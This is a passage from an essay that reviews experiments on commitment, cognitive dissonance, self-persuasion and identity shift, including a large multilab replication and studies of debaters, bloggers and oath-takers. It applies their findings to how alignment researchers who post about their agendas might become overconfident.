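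A survey of 95 students suggested that opinions can shift in a similar way. When asked directly, 92% agreed that a particular murderer should stay in prison for life. Only 68% agreed when they had first been asked whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance. Falk and Zimmermann attribute the difference to students wanting to be consistent with their first answer. But the first question also reminded students of an argument for mercy, which might have changed some minds by itself.

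### Holding out against an argument

The group in these experiments gave answers without reasons. Critics of a research agenda usually give reasons, so studies in which people face an argument are more relevant. In 1957 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Enid Campbell and Timothy Brock reported such a study in *The Effects of "Commitment" on Opinion Change Following Communication*. Students received one side of a public controversy, wrote down their opinion, and then received the other side. Some gave their opinion anonymously, while others expected it to be published under their names. The second side had less effect on the students who expected publication.

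Of the judgment experiments, this one is closest to a forum author's situation. Both groups had seen the same arguments and written something, so the prospect of signed publication seems to have made the difference. Signing had no such effect on the line judgments, perhaps because only the experimenter would see the students' answers. Readers might remember a published opinion, and an opinion on a controversy reveals more about its author than a mistake about the length of a line.

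If two comparable groups have the same evidence and revise by different amounts, they cannot both be revising correctly on average. But here, as in Kiesler and Sakumura's payment experiment, we don't know how much the arguments should have changed anyone's mind. Publication may have made students stubborn, or it may have kept them from being swayed too easily by whatever they had heard last. The experiment with peas is more informative because its question had a right answer.

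Kiesler was especially interested in what happens when somebody attacks a position that people have already acted on. The payment experiment was one such study. Kiesler's 1971 book reports another, a field study of people who had signed a petition for birth-control information in schools. Some of them then received a leaflet attacking the idea, and the leaflet made these signatories more willing to volunteer for the cause.

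People can volunteer more for a cause after hearing it criticized without becoming more confident in it, so this "boomerang" effect doesn't show that criticism makes advocates more certain. Someone who learns that a cause has active opponents has a new reason to help it, even if they are no more certain that it is right. Similarly, a researcher might spend more time defending an agenda after a hostile review while privately thinking a little less of it.

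*Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (1964), a research bulletin from the Educational Testing Service, set out to explain the opposite mismatch between belief and action, in which a persuasive message changes what people believe but not what they do. This pattern appeared only among people who had committed themselves to an opposing position before they received the message. People who had made no such commitment changed their behavior as well as their beliefs. In this case, prior commitment still allowed people to change their minds but mainly stopped them from acting on their new beliefs.

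If the same holds for research, an author might concede a critic's point in the comments and carry on with the project as before.

### Rewards for giving the same answer twice

One reason to stick to an answer is that other people may reward consistency. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, tested this by having some participants choose whom to rely on. According to the 2011 working paper, 64 "agents" looked at two texts for a minute each and estimated how often the letter "e" appeared, knowing that the number was the same in both. They earned up to €5 per estimate, depending on accuracy.

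Each of 32 "principals" then chose between two agents for a third estimation task, and the principal's pay depended on how well the chosen agent did. The principals knew only how far apart each agent's two estimates were. Three-quarters of them picked the more consistent agent. Agents whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31.

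An agent who was selected earned €10, on top of any pay for the third estimate, and the agents evidently anticipated how principals would choose. Their first and second estimates differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 among another 72 people who did the same two tasks without principals. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.94 with principals and 0.37 without them.

When nobody was choosing, people whose two estimates were close together also tended to be more accurate, so consistency was a fair clue to skill. That relationship disappeared once agents could win a prize for consistency, because the principals' preference gave good and bad estimators alike a reason to make their answers match.

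Agents who merely repeated their first estimate also wasted the new information the second text gave them about the number they were estimating. A researcher who interprets each new experiment to agree with their last post does the same thing on a larger scale.

But the experiment probably overstates how much forum readers would reward an author for repeating an answer. The principals had no other information, whereas readers can examine the author's reasons and may notice that a new result justified a different answer. The estimates also show only what the agents were willing to report, and some agents may have privately suspected that their second count was better.

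### A bystander with a book

People can become more attached to a course of action when somebody else is present, even if they have announced nothing. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people played a computer game in which they moved across a grid to either of two equally distant destinations. They earned a bonus for following the instructions to finish quickly in as few steps as possible. Occasionally, a random drift knocked them off course. In the last of ten rounds, the program instead waited until a player had clearly headed for one destination, then immediately pushed them so that the other was closer.

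A player who cared only about the number of steps would have switched. Among 50 people who played alone in a private room, 56% kept going to their original destination. In another group of 50, someone sat reading a book diagonally behind the player, supposedly to help with computer problems, and 86% kept going to their original destination. The figure was 88% when people played alongside a computer program they believed was another participant, and 92% when the other player was real.

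In the first nine rounds, players with a bystander took almost exactly as many unnecessary steps as players on their own, so they had not simply become flustered. Cheng and colleagues think that company made players treat sticking to a goal as a social norm, as if they had declared the goal. The difference in the decisive round is large, but each figure rests on that one round per player, and the groups were recruited separately.

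The experiment tested whether people persist with a goal rather than a belief. Every player could see which destination was now closer, but those who kept going preferred to finish what they had started, even though it took an extra step or two. The result is therefore evidence about whether a researcher will stay with an agenda after a better one appears, and much weaker evidence about whether they will recognise that it is better. More than half of the players persisted when they were alone in the room, so working in private would not remove the tendency to stay.

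## Essay and debate experiments: does arguing for a view change the arguer?

In the judgment experiments, people only had to give an answer. A researcher who writes a research agenda also gives reasons for it, and writing them out might change the researcher's own view before any critic replies. Psychologists test this effect by assigning people a position and having them argue for it. Because the experimenter picks the position, a later difference in opinion can't be due to supporters of that position having volunteered to write.

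In two studies from the mid-1950s, Janis and King had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' private opinions moved further toward that view than those of people who only listened to the speech or read a prepared text aloud. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments, a process psychologists now call self-persuasion. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, considered the evidence for this inconclusive and proposed cognitive dissonance as the explanation instead.

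### One dollar or twenty

Dissonance theory predicts that small fees change opinions more than large ones. Kelman had found this pattern in an earlier experiment, but more people had accepted the larger reward, so the groups weren't comparable and the prediction still needed a proper test.

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male Stanford students spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half an hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told them that some students heard beforehand how enjoyable the tasks were, and that the person who usually told them so couldn't come in that day. He offered some participants $1 to stand in and others $20.

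The student they had to convince was really working for the experimenters. When she mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, most participants assured her that it was very interesting. Afterwards, the participants met an interviewer who seemed to be evaluating experiments for the psychology department and did not know what each participant had received. He asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

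Participants who never had to praise the tasks rated them −0.45 on average. The average was −0.05 among those paid $20 to praise them and +1.35 among those paid $1, as dissonance theory predicts. Self-persuasion doesn't obviously explain the difference between the paid groups, because both worked from the same sheet of talking points.

The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Each average comes from 20 people, and if pay made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 3% of the time. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 participants, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five had become suspicious about the payment, which is a good reason to exclude them. But the other six had refused the job, told the woman the truth, or asked for her phone number to explain later. People who won't lie about a dull task are probably the least likely to decide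 that it was fun. If all 11 had rated the tasks as the unpaid group did, the gap between the two fees would have been 1.0 points instead of 1.4.

### From pay to choice

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of pay. In the usual version, students write a short essay in favour of a policy they dislike, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to start. Students who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for the essay, so they should experience more dissonance and move further toward supporting the policy. In the 1960s, other dissonance researchers, including Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen, came to treat choice as essential, though Festinger had not required it.

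In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran one such experiment, using a typical method, with 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on their campus. Ten argued for the ban after a reminder that they could refuse, ten argued for it under instruction, and ten freely argued against it. The students who had freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes the most. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) puts the difference at 2.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d), far above the 0.3 to 0.45 typical in social psychology. If attitude changes followed a bell curve, a random student from this group would have moved further toward the ban than a random student from the other two about 95% of the time.

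### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues modeled the largest study of cognitive dissonance so far on this experiment. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The main analysis covers 3,822 of them, because the team excluded people who had guessed the study's purpose, people who would not be at the same university the following year, and everyone from one laboratory with a very high dropout rate. Reviewers approved the design and analysis plan before anyone collected data, so the team couldn't try several analyses and report the most striking one.

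The students read that a university committee was considering an unpopular policy, which in nearly every laboratory was a substantial rise in tuition fees. Two groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of it. The third group instead wrote suggestions of other policies for future committees to look at, whereas Croyle and Cooper's third group had argued for its own view. Most students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier.

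| What the students did | How free they felt to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

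The reminder made students feel much freer, but it didn't affect their attitudes. The two groups that argued for the policy differed by d = −0.03 in their final attitudes and by d = 0.02 in how much their attitudes had changed. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were only 0.04 and 0.11. The average effect in experiments of this kind was 0.51 in one earlier meta-analysis and 0.81 in another.

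Freely arguing for the policy did make students more favourable to it than writing about other policies, with effects of d = 0.26 on final attitudes and d = 0.31 on attitude change. The effects were nearly the same when the team excluded students who had ignored the instructions, and they did not vary significantly between laboratories.

This is a small shift. The students who wrote about other policies also became more favourable, by almost half a point, perhaps partly because people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down. So the essay accounts for only about half a point on a nine-point scale, and the average writer still firmly opposed the policy. But five minutes of writing was enough to move students that far on a policy most of them strongly disliked.

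### What else could explain the essay effect

The replication therefore supports the claim that arguing for a view moves the arguer toward it. It doesn't support the claim that this shift depends on having a choice about whether to argue, which was the usual reason for attributing the shift to dissonance.

Willem Sleegers, who led the project with David Vaidis, was more positive about the theory, saying in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay effect "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". The effect fits the original version of the theory, in which inconsistency is enough to cause discomfort. But several other explanations also predict this effect, so it is only weak evidence for dissonance.

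Self-persuasion is probably the simplest alternative. It also explains why choice made no difference, since a student who had no choice about writing can still think of a good reason to raise fees. This result counts against dissonance, self-perception, impression management and reputation signalling, because free choice matters in all four. It counts less against them if the students who were told to write still felt fairly free.

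People can be right to change their minds through self-persuasion. Some of the students may never have considered what their university would do with the extra money, and if writing about it gave them a good argument, they were right to become a little less opposed. But they were told to argue only one side, and another five minutes on the case against higher fees might have moved them back. To revise their views correctly, they would have had to allow for the arguments they hadn't looked for.

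The students also rated the policy immediately after arguing for it, when their arguments were fresh in their minds. The experiment didn't test whether the shift lasted. Some students may have wanted to avoid contradicting what they had just written, which experiments with anonymous essays can test.

Vaidis and colleagues looked for more direct signs of dissonance by asking students how they had felt while writing. Both groups that argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the group that wrote about other policies. The team took this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. That conclusion seems hasty, because students might dislike arguing for higher fees whatever changed their minds.

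Among the students who freely argued for the policy, those who reported more discomfort or conflict ended up less favourable to it. This might also count against the idea that discomfort drove the change, since one might expect the most uncomfortable students to have moved the furthest. A dissonance theorist could reply that the students who changed their minds had relieved their discomfort by the time anyone asked about it. Vaidis and colleagues noted that dissonance researchers disagree about which pattern the theory predicts, so the students' answers can't settle whether discomfort drove the change.

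### The dispute over choice

Some defenders of the classic finding think the replication failed to create a difference in choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, pointed out that the students who were instructed to write the essay rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. If those students felt free enough to experience dissonance, both essay groups would have changed their attitudes for the same reason. The Harmon-Joneses suggested other possible problems, including the length of the essays, the pandemic, and a short unrelated task that came first and might have made the essay seem less important.

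Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that low-choice groups in nine earlier experiments had reported feeling even freer, yet the experimenters had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They were also wary of explanations people devised only after seeing the result. They argued that if a brief unrelated task can prevent dissonance, dissonance should hardly ever occur in daily life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else.

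The strength of the Harmon-Joneses' main objection depends on how choice affects dissonance. If more freedom produces more dissonance, the two-point gap in felt freedom should have led to at least some difference in attitudes. If people only have to feel free beyond some threshold, both groups could have passed it. Dissonance researchers disagree about which view is right. The threshold view would make little practical difference for people who write forum posts, since few of them feel less free than a student does when an experimenter tells them to start writing.

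In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the data, sorting the students by how free they said they had felt instead of by what the experimenter had told them. They found that students who argued for the policy moved toward it only if they reported high freedom of choice. The psychologists concluded that the perception of choice is crucial after all.

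The weakness of this approach is that nobody randomly assigned the students' feelings of freedom. As Sleegers and colleagues pointed out, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when arguing for them and also be harder to persuade. People who generally feel in control of their lives may also be more willing to change their opinions. The students rated their freedom after rating the policy, so those who had warmed to it may have found it easier to believe they had written the essay willingly. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer became less favourable to the fee rise, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

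The randomized comparison is better evidence. The experimenters' reminder increased how free participants felt by two points on average. If feeling freer changed attitudes, the reminder should have changed them too.

In a third commentary, Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann considered failed replications of classic findings more generally. Sleegers and colleagues report that the three found little support for blaming such failures on local conditions or inexperienced experimenters, as defenders often do. When a finding fails in a large project, it tends to fail in much the same way at every site, and researchers' publication records don't predict whether they will replicate an effect.

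Most of the older experiments were very small, so they give little reason to doubt the replication. Sleegers and colleagues looked at 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and varied choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and none was preregistered. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant in a standard test. If journals mainly published significant results, most published effects would be large even if the true effect were small or zero. Vaidis and colleagues tested choice rather than pay, so they did not directly refute the result with $1 and $20, but that result has the same weaknesses.

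### Fifteen minutes to prepare

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied people at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Students writing about tuition fees have little reason to argue well and usually little practice, but these debaters care about winning, and many travel to several competitions a year.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) describe the design in an earlier working paper. At four competitions, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys about 19 motions, such as one regretting that the EU had introduced freedom of movement. The debaters learned the motion and their side 15 minutes before they spoke, and could not look anything up. They answered one survey at the end of those 15 minutes and another right after the debate.

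The surveys measured three things. First, debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where a true statement would help one side. For the motion on free movement, the statement was about how many people in the UK saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Second, debaters estimated how likely each side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Third, they divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

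Debaters could win a prize for accurate probabilities. Their chance of winning it depended on the probability they stated:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who thinks a statement is 50% likely to be true and reports 50% has a 75% chance of winning the prize, which is the highest chance they can get.

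Before the debate began, debaters were already more likely to believe facts that suited their side and more confident that their side had the stronger case. The gap between the two sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure, and on two of the three measures it was larger than the gap associated with the debaters' own political views. The evidence that debaters became more willing to donate to causes on their side was weak, although *Self-Persuasion* (2019), a version of the paper based on only two of the competitions, had reported such a shift.

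Because the organisers assigned sides at random, this is good evidence that having to argue for a side makes people believe in it more. The effect appeared after fifteen minutes of private preparation, before the debaters had said anything in public, though they knew they would soon face an audience. If the same is true of researchers, some of a forum post's effect on its author's beliefs will occur during drafting, even if they never publish it.

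Schwardmann and colleagues found that the shift occurred partly because debaters put more work into arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for that imbalance. The essay writers may have made the same mistake. Economists call any shift toward the side one has to argue "self-persuasion", whatever the cause.

About an hour of debate did not correct the mistake. The gap between the assigned sides stayed nearly the same, although debaters now listed more arguments for their opponents' side than before. The two sides disagreed because they had prepared different arguments, so the gap should have shrunk once everyone had heard both sets. Differences linked to the debaters' own politics did shrink, which shows that the debaters were able to learn from the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues couldn't rule out a modest change, in either direction, in the gap between the assigned sides.

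At two of the competitions, the prize for accuracy was randomly set at either €5 or €50, and the larger prize did not significantly reduce the gap. Much larger penalties might work better, because exaggerating cost little even with the €50 prize. Under the scoring rule, a debater who believes 50% but says 70% has a 71% chance of the prize instead of 75%. If that answer is the one chosen for payment, the exaggeration costs €2 on average with the larger prize and 20 cents with the smaller one.

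More experienced and more successful debaters showed less bias about facts, but were just as overconfident in their side of the motion. Expert judges predicted that debaters would persuade themselves. So people who know about the bias and have argued both sides of many questions still don't avoid it entirely. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side scored higher, which suggests that it is easier to convince others of something one believes. Debaters may therefore have a motive to persuade themselves.

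Schwardmann and colleagues found effects about 21% as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. They suggest the difference may exist because laboratory experimenters chose unusually divisive topics, or because journals were more willing to publish large effects.

### When the writer already agrees

Unlike all these participants, an alignment researcher chose their position because they believe it. They would feel no dissonance before getting a bad result, but self-persuasion could make them more confident in their view from their first post.

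The large replication didn't test what happens when people argue for a view they already hold. Croyle and Cooper's study had included a group that did this, but Vaidis and colleagues dropped it because arguing for an attitude may strengthen it, citing a 2012 study by Briñol and colleagues. They wanted a comparison group whose opinions the writing wouldn't affect. That was sensible for a test of dissonance, but it left out the group most like researchers writing up their own agendas.

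It is hard to say whether the effect on a researcher would be larger or smaller. Students who have never looked for reasons to raise fees can quickly find some that are new to them, whereas a researcher usually knows the best arguments for their agenda before they start writing, so the first post may add little. But a researcher may go on writing for months, and each new post or reply to a critic is a reason to look for more arguments on the same side. Debaters, by contrast, get a different motion each round and often a different side, so the arguments they look for don't all support the same conclusion.

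Debaters also know that chance decided their side, which gives them an obvious reason to distrust their growing confidence, but they become more confident anyway. A researcher has no such reminder. If they come up with five new arguments for their agenda in a month, they may take this as a sign that the agenda is good, when it is partly a result of spending the month arguing for it. But unlike a debater with 15 minutes and no internet access, a researcher can run an experiment that could prove them wrong.

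As with self-perception, a researcher who has become too confident through writing may give a later bad result its full weight and still end up too confident, because they started too high. The essay experiments measured only the initial rise in confidence, since nobody then gave the writers new evidence against the policy. The debaters did hear the other side, and the gap that preparation had created was still there an hour later.

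## Tests that separate inner discomfort from concern for appearances

Students who spend five minutes arguing for higher tuition fees rate the policy a little more favourably afterwards. They may really mind it less, or they may only want to avoid contradicting what they just wrote. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to distinguish these explanations by controlling what others can learn about a participant. Some made false answers seem pointless, while others hid who had written a statement or had the writer throw it away. Later, researchers tested whether an audience can change how speakers see themselves.

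### A machine that seemed to read attitudes

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a procedure called the bogus pipeline. An experimenter attaches electrodes to a participant and says that the machine they connect to can measure attitudes from tiny physical reactions. To make this convincing, the experimenter has the machine display a few of the participant's opinions that the experimenter already knows. The experimenter then asks the participant to predict what the machine will show for the attitude under study. A participant who trusts the machine has little reason to give a false answer, since they expect the reading to contradict it.

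In 1978, Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi ran two induced-compliance experiments using a machine that participants believed could detect lies. After arguing against their own view, people who answered an ordinary questionnaire showed the usual shift in attitude, but people connected to the machine did not. This fits impression management, an explanation Tedeschi had helped to propose, which predicts that people will stop pretending once they expect to be caught. Dissonance and self-perception theories both predict a real change of attitude, which should have appeared on either measure.

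But the machine may also have given people something to blame for their discomfort. Electrodes make people nervous, and dissonance researchers had already found that people change their attitudes less when they can blame their discomfort on something else, such as a pill. In 1984 Stults, Messé and Kerr let some participants get used to the equipment before measuring their attitudes with it. Their attitudes shifted, while those of participants new to the machine did not. If the machine worked only by making people honest, getting used to it should have made no difference, unless familiarity also made people trust it less.

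The instructions may matter too. Someone asked to predict the machine's reading of their true feelings will probably think hard about what they felt before the experiment, which should weaken self-perception. The experiments with the machine are therefore decent evidence that the size of the shift depends on how the experimenter asks, but weak evidence that people who reported a shift on paper were pretending.

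### Removing the audience, then the statement

In 1984 Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice varied both choice and publicity to see whether either alone could change attitudes. Attitudes shifted even when participants had little reason to worry about how they looked, and shifted more when participants had a strong reason to worry.

Participants' views shifted even without an audience, which counts against impression management and reputation signalling as complete explanations. The audience's added effect is harder to explain. Some participants may have exaggerated a real change, but dissonance theory also predicts a larger shift in public.

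Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary*, went further by having participants throw away their written statements before rating a drink. Participants tasted a pleasant or unpleasant drink, then wrote a sentence saying that they liked it. Some had a high degree of choice about writing the sentence and others had little. Among people given the unpleasant drink, those with more choice rated the drink more highly. A second experiment, with a different act and a different way of varying choice, gave the same result.

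Once the paper was in the bin, nobody could compare it with the later rating, so impression management and reputation signalling predict little or no effect. However, the experimenter had asked for the sentence and so knew roughly what it said. A third experiment addressed Bem's self-perception theory, which does not predict physiological arousal. The conditions meant to produce dissonance also increased participants' arousal.

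These experiments fit the dissonance column of the prediction table better than any others on induced compliance. Their main weakness is that their evidence for dissonance is a difference between high and low choice, and choice made no difference to attitudes when 39 laboratories tested it in 2024. Baumeister and Tice also worked at a time when a typical essay experiment had only about a dozen people in each condition. No project on the scale of the 2024 replication has repeated either set of experiments.

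Harmon-Jones and colleagues were arguing against dissonance researchers who held that people feel dissonance when they are responsible for a bad result of their actions, and that inconsistency alone does not cause it. In *Motivational Basis of Dissonance*, Scher and Cooper reported that people who felt responsible for an unwanted consequence experienced dissonance whether their essay had argued for or against their own opinion.

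The discarded sentence had no consequences, so consequences don't seem to be necessary. They could still be sufficient, and Scher and Cooper's result is one of the few that covers people who argue for what they already believe. Suppose a researcher's posts have persuaded three students to spend their doctorates on an agenda that now looks doubtful. The researcher could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the agenda is sounder than it looks. Writing the same arguments in a private notebook would have misled nobody, so publication would matter here because readers acted on the posts, whether or not they knew the author's name.

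### Playing a part in public

These experiments measured people's attitudes to a policy or a drink. An author known for an agenda may also come to see themselves as someone who believes in it. Part of this process is called reflected appraisal, which Wallace and Tice, in *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*, define as the processes by which people's perceptions of how others view them influence how they view themselves.

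In 1992, Tice tested the role of an audience in research that Gonzales and Hancock later described and adapted in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008). Participants answered questions as if they were introverted or extraverted, drawing on real experiences that fitted the part. In the public condition, they gave personal details such as their name and home town, and knew somebody was listening. In the private condition, they were anonymous and had no listener. Afterwards, participants in the public condition were more likely to say they really had the trait.

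In a 2006 study by Kelly and Rodriguez, each participant recorded two videos, one as an introvert and one as an extravert, and learned that other people would see only one of them. Participants' views of themselves moved toward the personality they had played in that video. Everyone had played both parts, so if people inferred their personality from their own behavior, the two performances should have roughly cancelled out. If participants put equal effort into both videos, the expected audience must have caused the shift.

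Gonzales and Hancock ran an online version of the experiment. Of 78 students, 76 agreed to play the part they were given. They answered four questions about what they did with friends, their family holidays, their other activities, and the most important thing they had learned at college. Half typed their answers into a document they saved under a number. The other half published theirs on a blog, where they could see their post next to invented ones that the experimenters had written. Both groups expected a psychology graduate student to analyse their answers.

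The students then privately rated their true personality on ten scales, with totals from 10 (extremely introverted) to 110 (extremely extraverted). Among the bloggers, those who had played extraverts scored 76.7 and those who had played introverts scored 63.3. Among the students who wrote in a document, those who had played extraverts scored lower than those who had played introverts (71.4 versus 80.6), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

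If the effect is real, most of the explanations don't easily account for it. Students rated themselves in private, and everyone knew that the experimenter had assigned the parts, so nobody would have looked dishonest by giving a different answer, which counts against impression management. The effect also counts against self-perception, because students in both groups could observe themselves giving much the same kind of answers. Dissonance theory can explain both facts if a public performance is harder to dismiss, and reflected appraisal predicts them directly.

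The evidence is fragile, however. Each group had only about 19 students, and nobody measured their personalities beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. The contrast between blog and document also depends heavily on the odd reversal among the students who wrote privately. If the two private groups had scored the same, the published figures imply that chance alone would produce a contrast at least as large about 12% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. Students who played extraverts on the blog scored only about five points higher than those who did so in a document, and the difference was not significant. About three-quarters of the contrast came from the students who played introverts.

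Words such as "always" and "absolutely" were also more common in the blog posts (1.58% of words) than in the private documents (1.19%). Students who used more of these words did not shift further toward their assigned trait, so confident wording doesn't explain the result. But authors who write more confidently in public than in private could give readers, and perhaps eventually themselves, an exaggerated idea of how sure they were.

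### The blog without the names

Gonzales and Hancock's bloggers had to begin with their name, age, main subject, home town and hall of residence, while the experimenters discouraged the other students from identifying themselves. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of publishing with the effect of giving one's name. In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011) asked 212 students the same four questions but didn't ask for the personal details.

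Some bloggers also received feedback, in a comment supposedly from a graduate student at another university, confirming that they came across as introverted or extraverted. Students in the private condition submitted their answers to a made-up computer program, which gave half of them a similar verdict after five seconds. The table puts both experiments on the same scale from 1 to 11, where higher scores mean more extraverted. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded figures.

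| Setting | Played an introvert | Played an extravert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzales and Hancock: blog, with name | 6.33 | 7.67 | 1.34 |
| Gonzales and Hancock: private document | 8.06 | 7.14 | −0.93 |
| Walther and colleagues: blog, no feedback | 8.50 | 8.62 | 0.12 |
| Walther and colleagues: blog, confirming comment | 7.88 | 8.83 | 0.95 |
| Walther and colleagues: private form, no feedback | 7.94 | 8.58 | 0.64 |
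| Walther and colleagues: private form, confirming verdict | 7.49 | 8.69 | 1.20 |

Publishing on a blog without feedback had almost no effect. The margin of error on that gap is nearly a full point in each direction, so a moderate effect is possible. But with or without feedback, the gap was larger among students who wrote privately than among those who blogged, which is the opposite of what the earlier experiment found.

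Walther and colleagues still concluded that the performance, the public setting and the feedback had worked together. Their main test checked whether the eight averages followed a predicted order. The difference between introverts and extraverts counted towards a good fit, so the data could pass even if publicity contributed nothing. The evidence for feedback is stronger, since feedback widened that difference in both settings. But judging from the published averages and spreads, an increase this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time if feedback had no effect.

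The best-supported finding is that playing a part moved students' views of themselves by about 0.7 points on average, whether or not they did so in public. Self-persuasion could explain this. The students had been told to look through their own lives for examples of the trait, and someone who has just listed several evenings at home with a book may reasonably feel a bit more introverted. Neither experiment varied names separately, so we can't tell whether names were responsible for the effect in the 2008 study. If they were, that would matter for forums, because established authors are identifiable even when they use a pseudonym.

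A larger study found no shift. Jorge Peña and Dillon Hill published their plan beforehand and measured the personalities of 228 students about a week before the experiment. The students then played an introvert or an extravert in a virtual-reality classroom that was either empty or full of virtual students. Those who played extraverts did not see themselves as more extraverted afterwards, with or without the virtual audience. Peña told Dolan (2020), in *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments*, that giving people feedback seemed to work more reliably than asking them to act out a trait.

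A classroom of computer-generated students is a poor substitute for real readers, so this result doesn't refute the earlier ones. But it does make it less likely that a brief performance is enough to change how people see themselves. Walther and Lew's review of this research, *Self-transformation online through alternative presentations of self*, found that studies differ in whether participants have an audience, receive responses and choose how to present themselves. Experimenters seldom test rival explanations in the same study, so it is hard to tell why some experiments find an effect and others don't.

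### How far a student's blog post is from a forum post

Of the laboratory studies, the blog experiments most resemble posting on a forum, since people published what they wrote, under their own name in at least one experiment, and then reported privately on themselves. But the posts were short answers to four easy questions on an obscure website, and in the 2008 experiment an assistant in the next room deleted each post as soon as the student had finished. No student had to answer a critic, and nobody's job or reputation depended on what they had written. The bloggers in the 2008 experiment rated how identifiable they felt at only 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.1 for the students who wrote privately.

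Because the stakes were low, the effect could be much stronger for real authors. Gonzales and Hancock suggested that repeated posts might gradually and lastingly change how people see themselves, though they did not test this. An alignment researcher may post for years and meet their readers at conferences. But the effect could also be weaker for researchers. The students were describing how sociable they were, and most people can find examples of themselves being sociable or unsociable. A researcher whose experiment has failed has less freedom to choose evidence that fits their view.

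As in the essay experiments, people received no new evidence after they had posted. A researcher who had come to identify with an agenda might find a bad result more painful and resist it more, but the experiments did not test this.

The feedback was also more uniform than feedback on a forum, because every comment agreed with the part the student was playing. An author who posts on LessWrong may get both 90 points of karma and a long objection from someone they respect. If confirmation strengthens a self-image, the karma might strengthen the author's, but these experiments didn't test what happens when a reader replies that the author is wrong.

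### An oath that nobody could check

People may also behave as if someone were watching when nobody is. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026) tested this with promises in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, using far more people and much stricter secrecy than the older experiments.

Participants in a laboratory in Lyon played a game in pairs. The computer dealt an "adviser" three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The adviser told an "investor" how many stars there were, and the investor decided whether to invest. The computer then drew one of the three cards, and the investment paid off if that card had a star. Advisers earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, so they had a strong reason to exaggerate. They played 18 rounds with randomly changing partners, who did not know the advisers' identities.

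The experimenters told every adviser to report the true number. In three of the conditions, advisers also had to type an oath on their honour to be honest throughout. The investor only sometimes knew about the oath. In the strictest condition, the experimenters could not link a broken oath to a person either, because they stayed out of the room and someone who knew nothing about the experiment handed out the payments in envelopes.

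| Condition | Advisers | Truthful in every round |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 76 | 9.2% |
| Oath that nobody could trace | 75 | 38.7% |
| Oath known to the experimenters | 73 | 39.7% |
| Oath known to the investor as well | 77 | 74.0% |

An oath that nobody could trace made advisers about four times as likely to be truthful throughout. Letting the experimenters identify oath-breakers seemed to make no difference, although the groups were small enough that a true difference of 15 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. But telling the investor about the oath had a large additional effect. The untraceable oath had a little under half the effect of the public one, which happens to be close to the share of the effect that remained with the erasable pad in the experiment with lines.

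Advisers who broke the oath also tended to avoid lies that could be exposed. A false claim of three stars is exposed if the computer draws a blank card, but an adviser who falsely claims two can blame bad luck. Among advisers who lied at least once, those without an oath claimed three stars in 27.8% of the rounds in which it was false, compared with 15.9% for those under an oath that the investor did not know about. They earned less by holding back, because investors in that condition invested after 89.5% of announcements of three stars but only 72.6% of announcements of two.

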